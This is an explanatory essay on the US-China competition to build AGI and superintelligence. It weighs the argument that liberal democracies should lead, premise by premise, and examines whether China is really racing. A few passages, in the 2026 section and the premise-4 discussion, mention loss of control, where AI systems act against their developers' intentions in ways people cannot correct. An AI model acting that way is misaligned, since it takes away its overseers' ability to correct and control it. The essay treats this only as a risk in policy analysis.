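# The race between nations to build AGI and superintelligence, and the argument that liberal states should lead it

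## The contest over advanced AI and the terms used for it

The "AI race" is the usual name for the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Private companies build most of the systems, but governments have written national strategies around them, funded research, restricted trade in the chips they run on and, especially in Washington, described the competition as one that a single country will win. Three of President Trump's senior officials wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A year later, Quaggin's *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026) reported that American officials were casting their own country as the superhero and China as the supervillain.

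Many people who describe AI development as a race also argue that a country with liberal values ought to win it. Kempe (2025), in the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, described the choice as "authoritarian efficiency or democratic dynamism", with the winner's values setting global norms. Others think that talk of a race is harmful, or that no such race is happening. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study Chinese AI policy, called the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading" in The Wire China in 2025. Both camps use the same few terms but don't always mean the same things by them.

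### AGI and ASI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. A single AGI system could, for example, keep a company's accounts, repair its software and draft its contracts, each about as well as the people who now do those jobs, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, let each contributor choose a definition. It reports that most of them described a system that does important tasks at or above human level, across a general range, and with some autonomy.

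Beyond that core, the definitions diverge, sometimes within a single sentence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched human abilities would meet the first description but not the second. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, reported a common definition that covers only "most" cognitive tasks but includes the claim that AGI would bring crucial strategic advantages to whoever reaches it first. That claim is a forecast about world politics, not a property of a machine, and anyone who accepts it as part of the definition has already accepted much of the case for racing.

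Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual domains. The best human chess players have been unable to match the best programs for many years, and an ASI would have a similar advantage over people in fields such as physics, law and military planning. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a report from the progressive American news site Common Dreams (2026), also included self-improvement in the definition, meaning that the system could do the research that makes its successors better, though not every definition requires this.

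American official usage has recently made the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. In Executive Order 14434, of September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV (2026), in *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, pointed out that the new wording does not mean any machine has surpassed human intelligence. An American statement about leading the world in "SI" is therefore about AI in general, and ASI in the strict sense has yet to be built.

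Neither AGI nor ASI has an agreed threshold. A system that could do most cognitive tasks but not all of them would meet one of the definitions of AGI above and fail the other. Even if everyone settled on "most", someone would still have to list the tasks, decide whether to compare the system with a competent professional or the best in the field, and say how much help it may have. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system can be well above the threshold in mathematics and below it in running a project for a month. Testing for ASI poses a further problem because, past some point, human examiners would struggle to set hard enough questions or check the answers.

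The AI race lacks the clear finish line of the space race, to which Trump's officials compared it. A Moon landing is a public event with a date, and both superpowers could see who had managed it. Kempe, who wants the United States to win, conceded that no single measure captures the AI race and that its successes will be less dramatic. The lack of a finish line also affects security. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, notes that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not the belief is true.

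### Frontier, compute and lead

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time, so the models in it keep changing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in late 2024, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged in The Wire China that it matched the Western frontier. Two years later, the same model is well behind.

Compute means the chips and processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. One example is the H200, a processor from the American firm Nvidia. The American broadcaster VOA (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that Washington allows the H200 into China only under licence. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of such chips working together. The chips need not be in the same country as the people using them, because cloud companies rent out processing capacity over the internet. The U.S.-China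 Economic and Security Review Commission therefore warned of "leakage", meaning that a Chinese company may be able to use advanced compute that never enters China.

A lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. If an American company releases a model in January and no Chinese model equals it in a given capability until August, the American lead in that capability is seven months. Journalists often quote a gap in test scores instead. VOV, for example, cited Stanford AI Index figures showing the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The two measures are easy to confuse, but one can't be converted into the other at a fixed rate, because a small difference in scores may take a follower a week or a year to close.

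It also matters what a country leads in. In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on the race narrative, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why the discussion leaves out manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. Even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which wants America to race, gave a mixed assessment in 2024, judging the United States ahead in AI models and total compute and China clearly ahead in advanced batteries, with advantages on each side in data.

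### The companies and the states

In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Nvidia designs most of the chips they use. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and Huawei is China's main hope for domestic chips. Several of the Chinese companies publish their models openly, so anyone can download and modify them. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the world standard for open releases by 2025.

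Observers disagree about how much control each government has over its companies. Kempe argues that Washington cannot direct its technology firms to a national purpose, while Beijing does so routinely and Chinese firms that fail to serve the Communist Party run a serious risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, noted movement in the other direction, including a Chinese law of April 2025 that promised private businesses stronger protection. Both observations could be right, since a party can loosen its hold on ordinary business and keep the power to intervene when it wants to. Accounts of what "America" or "China" does with AI usually leave out the companies involved, which have their own reasons for acting.

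Frontier AI also depends heavily on a few partners of the United States. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on them, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea therefore have a say in the contest. American limits on what China may buy work much better when these governments apply similar limits, and the White House listed aligning protection measures globally among its tasks.

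Most states belong to neither camp. They have no frontier AI developer and no indispensable factory, and so far they mainly choose whose AI to build on. The United States and China are both courting them. The White House wants American chips, models and applications to be the world's "gold standard". President Xi Jinping has offered developing countries help with AI and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he also proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. For a government in Africa or South-East Asia, price and control over its own data may well matter more than which country has the best model.

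### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states have fewer such options, and no authority above them to enforce a promise of restraint.

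Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. Germany, which had trade and colonies to lose, built a powerful navy. The British took this as preparation for an attack on them. They reasoned that a German naval victory would open the way for the German army to invade Britain, whereas a British victory would not help Britain invade Germany. Jervis calls the British view half correct. The German navy was meant for use against Britain, but the British overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

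Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on how much a state would lose by holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that expects ruin will act at the first ambiguous sign. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on this question. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. Jervis adds that extreme differences in values and ideology worsen the dilemma because they give each side more to lose.

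AI shows a similar pattern. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to protect its own security. In March 2023 China's State Council, its cabinet, cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recorded that statement, read China's programmes as an attempt to dominate the technologies of the future, and recommended a larger American effort. Each government sees its own steps as defensive. But the security dilemma can't be the whole explanation. The Commission also traces China's state-led technology drives to the Mao era, long before any American limits on AI chips. Jervis's example, too, includes a German fleet that really was aimed at Britain.

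### How AI came to be described as a national race

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In it, the council called AI "a new focus of international competition", admitted that China trailed in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

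In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to move first, and that the government would have to do the work through contracts with AI companies.

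The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The Action Plan declared that America and its allies must win the AI race as they had won the space race, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

These documents all use the language of competition, but their goals differ, and a country could achieve any one of them while failing at another. The State Council's targets for 2030 include an AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan and wide use of AI in public services and defence. The Commission wanted AGI before anyone else had it. The White House wanted the world to use American products.

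### AI at the end of 2026

AI systems now do a lot of work that recently required trained specialists. On one test of real software problems, leading systems' success rate rose from about 60% to nearly 100% within a year, according to Stanford figures reported by VOV. High scores on a fixed set of problems are weaker evidence of how well these systems handle long, open-ended projects that have no known answer in advance. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model. The claim was unverified when Common Dreams reported it.

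That same month Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but Wang was also urging the whole industry to leave its "default path", which suggests he wasn't only advertising.

Governments treat advanced AI as a security matter partly because of how a rival's armed forces could use it. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. The US Treasury secretary said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though no written statement from their talks included this.

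Other dangers don't depend on which country is ahead. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon worries most about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and Miles Brundage argues that the speed of the competition leads companies and states to cut corners on safety. Wang feared loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. A country years ahead of its rival could still face that danger from a domestically built model.

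## The argument that liberal states should lead, premise by premise

The liberal-leadership argument holds that countries with liberal values should be first to build the most powerful AI and should stay ahead in it afterwards. Liberal values here means those of a liberal democracy: elected government limited by law, individual rights, courts and a free press. Supporters seldom lay the argument out in steps. In its strongest form it has five premises:

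1. Rivals are trying to build ASI and will not stop.
2. Whoever leads gains very great power.
3. A liberal leader would use that power better than an authoritarian one.
4. A liberal state can keep a lead, and the lead gives it time for safety.
5. If the liberal side alone holds back, an authoritarian state takes the lead.

Conclusion: liberal states should keep or widen their lead.

Premises 2 and 3 explain why it matters who is ahead. It would matter little outside the industry if a lead brought only a larger share of the software market, or if liberal governments would behave no better than authoritarian ones. Premises 1 and 5 address the obvious alternative of liberal states declining to build ASI. Premise 4 must establish that the effort can succeed and that success would help address the technology's dangers.

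Premise 3 can be true even if liberal governments would use the power badly, as long as authoritarian ones would use it worse. Premise 5 might be false even if premise 1 is true, because a rival may be trying as hard as it can and still depend on copying the leader. In that case, the leader's restraint would slow both of them.

Most of this case comes from five texts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "The Free World Must Prevail" as a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), his essay series on the approach of superintelligence. In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a Washington Post article that Ma (2024) quoted at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a strategy for democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*,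 which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel. The fifth text is *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic released in May 2026.

### The reasons for each premise

Aschenbrenner supports premise 1 with a forecast. In 2024 he ranked Chinese models with the second tier of American ones at best, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI. He expected Beijing and Washington to wake up as AI started doing the work of software engineers, AI revenue soared, and both governments saw what falling behind would mean for national power. China could then compete by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. Aschenbrenner allowed that the Chinese government might be incompetent or might overregulate AI, but he thought it wiser to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

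Altman pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world. Anthropic noted that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing frontier AI. But premise 1 is about ASI, and a government can want to lead in AI without trying to build ASI.

The case for premise 2 rests mostly on what an ASI could do for military research. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best humans, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when he puts the American-led coalition's technological lead in sensors, stealth and guided weapons at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition. The coalition won the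 ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Superiority on this scale would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one actor could impose its will on all others.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei likens a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* how a small lead might grow into such a gap. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further away. Anthropic's *2028* makes the more modest prediction that frontier AI will shape the military balance and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks.

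Premise 3 begins with the fact that past dictators needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Soldiers could decline to fire on a crowd, and informers could decline to report people. Amodei argues that autonomous drones, AI surveillance and personalised propaganda could remove the need for their cooperation. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic army programmed to obey one leader would never stage a coup, so the dictatorship might last indefinitely. Altman also worried about people outside these regimes. In an extract that OODA Loop (2024) republished, he predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force foreign companies to share user data, build new cyberweapons and closely guard AI's medical and educational benefits.

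The liberal side of the comparison gets less attention. Aschenbrenner prefers free societies for the unusual reason that he doesn't know what the right values are. He trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors, and fears that an authoritarian ASI would end all of them. Amodei is warier of democratic governments. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power by severity, and puts democracies with strong AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. He would arm democracies with AI for their defence but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

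Premise 4 combines two claims, that a leader can stay ahead and that being ahead makes AI safer. Advocates attach conditions to the first. Aschenbrenner thought better algorithms might soon help American labs as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that China would steal them unless the labs improved their security. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead in models at several months or more and thought the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon. Amodei thinks withholding chips could hold China back for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own.

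The safety claim is mainly about what Aschenbrenner calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Developers might then need to pause for months to make sure they could still control their systems. If the leader paused for six months while its rival kept going, a leader that started two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead, but one that started two months ahead would be four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects a government with only a two-month lead to skip the pause. Anthropic sees a similar pressure in ordinary business, where a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Amodei discussed the deliberate use of a lead again in September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier".

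For premise 5, Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. He adds that if every company in the democratic world stopped, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is too valuable for them to give up and he sees no way to enforce a halt. Altman offered less of an argument. In the article that Ma quoted, he wrote that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with "no third option".

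Premise 5 covers only one-sided restraint, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why both sides won't hold back together. Aschenbrenner tries to supply one by comparing a ban on ASI to nuclear arms control. After the cuts of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building some more. If no country had nuclear weapons, one that secretly built a few could threaten everybody. He thinks a ban on ASI would resemble this second case, because a secret programme could gain a decisive lead within months and each side would fear that the other had started one.

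The five texts rely on the premises to different degrees:

| Text | 1. Rivals will not stop | 2. Great power | 3. Liberal leader better | 4. Lead lasts, gives time for safety | 5. One-sided restraint fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Working assumption | Yes, decisive | Yes | Both claims | Yes, and expects treaties to fail too |
| Altman, 2024, as quoted by Ma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeping the lead | Yes, with little argument |
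| Amodei, 2024 | Takes it for granted | Yes | Yes | A lead, perhaps temporary, for bargaining | Takes it for granted |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, possibly decisive | Yes, with limits on democracies | Both claims, for a few years | Yes, argues it at length |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, in a continuing contest | Yes | Both claims, 12 to 24 months | Discusses weak export controls, not a halt |

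### Two scenarios and four fronts

Anthropic presented the argument as a choice for American policymakers. In May 2026 the American lead in compute was far larger than the lead in models. Anthropic cited an analysis of company plans finding that Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs had still stayed close in model quality, which Anthropic attributed to their talent and two workarounds. They obtained restricted American chips, through smugglers or by renting time in data centres outside China. They also used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

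In the first scenario for 2028, Washington has acted against both workarounds. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. American AI underpins the world economy, and Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. More countries want to work with the United States because it is ahead, and their support helps it stay ahead. Washington also has more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

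In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy, armed forces and hacking units. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI to lower-income countries from data centres that run on older chips. Anthropic's introduction to the paper raises the possibility that China overtakes America outright, but in the detailed version China gains the advantage without ever having the best model.

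China can do so because, in Anthropic's view, the competition has four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models. Anthropic considers this the most important front, since better models also help to win customers.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in their businesses and public services.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
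- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies. Anthropic expects this to matter but leaves it out of the scenarios.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. Almost the only difference between the two scenarios is what American policymakers do. Neither describes a future in which both governments agree to slow down, or one in which the United States is far ahead and loses control of its own AI.

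### Four conclusions that people run together

"Liberal states should lead" can mean at least four things. The most demanding is American primacy, the view that the United States should be ahead of every other country. The White House's aim of "global dominance" is an example. On this view, it would be a problem if a Japanese or British company took the lead, even though Japan and Britain are democracies.

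An entente of democracies would have no such problem. Amodei proposed this "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, taking the name from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up its AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. At best, he hopes, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War had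 ended and democracy seemed to have triumphed.

Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described the coalition's terms in more detail. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country willing to meet its standards, ideally including the whole world eventually.

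*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published by the Hoover Institution, also calls for the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The paper argues that this can't be a purely American project because allied leaders will put their own countries first, so the plan has to serve the defence of the coalition as well as American national security. Outsiders may not see much difference between entente and primacy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the strategy harms American security, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

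A third conclusion is that liberal states should lead because a lead gives them time to work on safety, even if that uses up the lead. If American developers were 18 months ahead and spent a year of that making sure they could control their systems, someone who wanted the lead for safety would approve, but someone who wanted American primacy might think they had wasted most of it.

The least demanding conclusion is that liberal states should avoid falling behind, which parity with China would achieve. It also needs only a weaker version of premise 3, since one can oppose domination by an authoritarian state without believing that a liberal state would use the same power well. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come close to this position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They warn that an all-out race to AGI would itself endanger American security.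 Drawing on the Cold War nuclear stand-off, they instead propose making the AI sector more resilient and deterring conflict while American technological progress continues.

Aschenbrenner draws several of these conclusions in one chapter: the United States must win, an alliance of democracies needs a healthy lead, and the leaders should be ready to "cash in" part of that lead for safety. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. These positions are compatible, but each needs its own argument. For example, the need for time during an intelligence explosion supports having a lead of a year or two while the danger lasts, but not permanent superiority.

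### Acceleration and denial

A country can widen its lead by developing faster or by slowing its rival down. Acceleration includes building data centres and power stations, funding research and speeding up permits. Denial covers export controls on chips and chip-making machinery, protection against model theft, and measures to stop distillation.

Most of the advocates want some mix of scaling quickly and blocking adversaries. The entente strategy of 2024 included both. Altman, in the article that Ma quoted, asked for "significantly larger quantities" of AI infrastructure, tighter security and a clear policy on export controls. Anthropic's *2028* leaned further towards blocking adversaries. Two of its three requests were to cut off Chinese access to American chips and models, and the third was for Washington to promote American AI abroad.

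Advocates of a lead disagree about how far to restrict China's access to chips. Some want to sell American chips as widely as possible, including to China, so that the world comes to depend on American technology. Amodei compares selling them to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks China will develop its own chips whatever happens, and that American sales would only help it through the years that matter most.

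Someone can accept all five premises and still favour denial alone. Suppose that the United States is eight months ahead and that new chip controls set Chinese labs back by a year. The American lead would grow to 20 months, so American developers could spend six months on extra safety work and remain 14 months ahead. If the United States had instead gained that year by acceleration, its lead would also be 20 months, but ASI would arrive a year earlier. Researchers would have a year less to learn how to control it, and governments a year less to prepare.

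The premises therefore give no reason to prefer acceleration. Premise 5 concerns the danger of holding back until an authoritarian rival takes over, and a leader that slows down but stays in front avoids that danger. People who favour acceleration need further reasons, such as the medical and economic benefits of getting advanced AI sooner, or doubts about whether denial works.

Amodei comes close to the denial-only position in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wants to withhold chips and chipmaking machinery from authoritarian states for a few years, giving democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. Common laws and standards would then govern competition between companies within the democracies. But he also wants development to go fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably, so it is unclear how much of the buffer he would use for more careful development.

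### The authors' interests

Several of the people who make this argument stand to gain if governments accept it. Altman and Amodei run two of the leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Eric Schmidt, one of Zelikow's co-authors, is a former chief executive of Google and invests in AI companies. A government that believes it must lead may buy AI for its armed forces, keep Chinese competitors out of foreign markets and help companies build data centres. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Altman's article also suggests in general terms that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic asked for a law to make clear that distillation attacks, which copy its products and those of other companies, are illegal.

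These interests don't make any of the premises false. Whether China is trying to build ASI depends on what people in China are doing, not on whether Altman or one of his critics makes the claim. The argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it either, only on whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

The authors' interests matter more when readers have to take their word for something. AI companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders can't check, and they choose which evidence to publish and which policies to compare. Anthropic reported, for example, that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025. That may well be correct, but Anthropic competes with those labs, so the figure is worth checking against a source that doesn't. Claims that go against an author's interest call for less suspicion. Amodei lists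 AI companies among the actors that could misuse AI to gain power, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to do, and he asks for close public scrutiny of them.

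## Whether there is a race, and whether China is running it

Premise 1 of the liberal-leadership argument is that rivals, in practice China, are trying to build ASI and will not stop. This is true only if China is aiming at ASI itself and would continue even if the United States slowed down.

### What counts as a race

A race in the strict sense has four features. The competitors share a goal, there is a clear finish line, the winner gains much more than the runner-up, and each competitor knows about the others and adjusts its effort to theirs. Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott's expeditions to the South Pole had all four. Both men wanted to reach the same spot, and Scott learned on his way south that Amundsen was going too. Scott arrived five weeks after the Norwegians and had little left to gain.

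Other kinds of competition have only some of these features:

| | Shared goal | Finish line | Large gain from being first | Mutual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arms race | Yes, to be stronger than the rival | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Market rivalry | Yes, customers and profit | No | Sometimes, though latecomers often win | Yes |
| Lasting contest for advantage | Partly, since aims can differ | No | Usually temporary | Yes |

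An arms race has no finish line. Before 1914 Britain aimed to have more battleships than Germany, and it could always build another. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races rather than a single contest between the United States and China, because AI is general-purpose software, more like electricity than a weapon.

Anthropic sees no finish line in AI and calls the competition an "ongoing contest for advantage". Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes the writer Dan Wang, who takes a similar view. Wang doubts that an American lab could keep superintelligence to itself, because Chinese labs would follow closely, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States to the atomic bomb.

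Whether the competition has a finish line affects policy. A government near a finish line has reason to spend everything it has, while one in a lasting contest must keep some resources for the next year and can recover from a bad year. If the first ASI gave its owner permanent superiority, building it would in effect be a finish line. That depends on premise 2, while premise 1 concerns the shared goal.

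Competition between American companies fits the definition of a race better than competition between the US and Chinese governments does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they are working towards very powerful general AI, and they watch each other's releases closely. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution describes one race among about five companies and another between the superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the more sceptical view that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and that the real race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies. If that is right, the race would continue even if China dropped out.

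### Signs that China is pursuing AGI

The clearest evidence comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's destination was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, calling AGI "a certainty" and ASI the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group that follows Chinese policy. In the three stages of Wu's roadmap, AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu's statement is the kind of evidence premise 1 requires, since it is about ASI and comes from the head of a very large company.

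In June 2026 the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with American labs on AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI improving itself a very plain idea. Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

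Spending is harder to interpret, because a data centre that trains a frontier model can also run a shopping assistant. The totals show how much a company wants AI, but not what kind. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Brookings, another Washington think tank, compared this with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average for those four. Chinese budgets have grown since then. *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reported in late 2026 that ByteDance was raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion and that Tencent's had risen 176% in a year.

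State spending presents the same difficulty. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. But some of the largest chip programmes began years before the American export controls, and before ChatGPT, so they can't be evidence of a recent decision to build ASI. The Jamestown Foundation sees a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. On this reading, the Communist Party doesn't need its own AGI laboratory, and its talk of practical applications doesn't mean it is indifferent to AGI.

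Some state-funded research in China does aim at AGI by a different route. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring "embodied" approaches alongside large language models. An embodied system learns by acting in an environment, often through a robot, and observing the results. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a similar Chinese theory, in which a machine improves itself through a closed loop of acting and observing. Counting only language models and the chips that train them would miss this work, but it is still research into several possible methods and nothing like a crash programme.

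### Signs that China has other priorities

The Chinese government's main AI policy, the AI+ initiative that the State Council launched in August 2025, aims to spread the use of AI in industry, public services and daily life. According to OhmyNews, it aims for new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to fully enter an AI economy and society by 2035. A country could meet the 2027 and 2030 targets with models that already exist.

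Officials also report progress in these terms. In December 2026 the industry ministry announced that more than 30% of large industrial firms were using AI, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, already above the State Council's 2030 target of one trillion. But the ministry also said it would focus on advanced chips, fundamental algorithms and research into brain-inspired AI, so its plans include more than adoption.

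Chinese policy texts combine competitive language with practical aims. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu 2026) discusses the AI frontier and the competition around it in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under the industry ministry, repeated the leadership's call to seize the "commanding heights". He was referring to industrial applications of AI, though the phrase could easily alarm a reader in Washington. He also wrote that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution", but his evidence was that companies were releasing larger models at shorter intervals, not that AI systems were designing their own successors.

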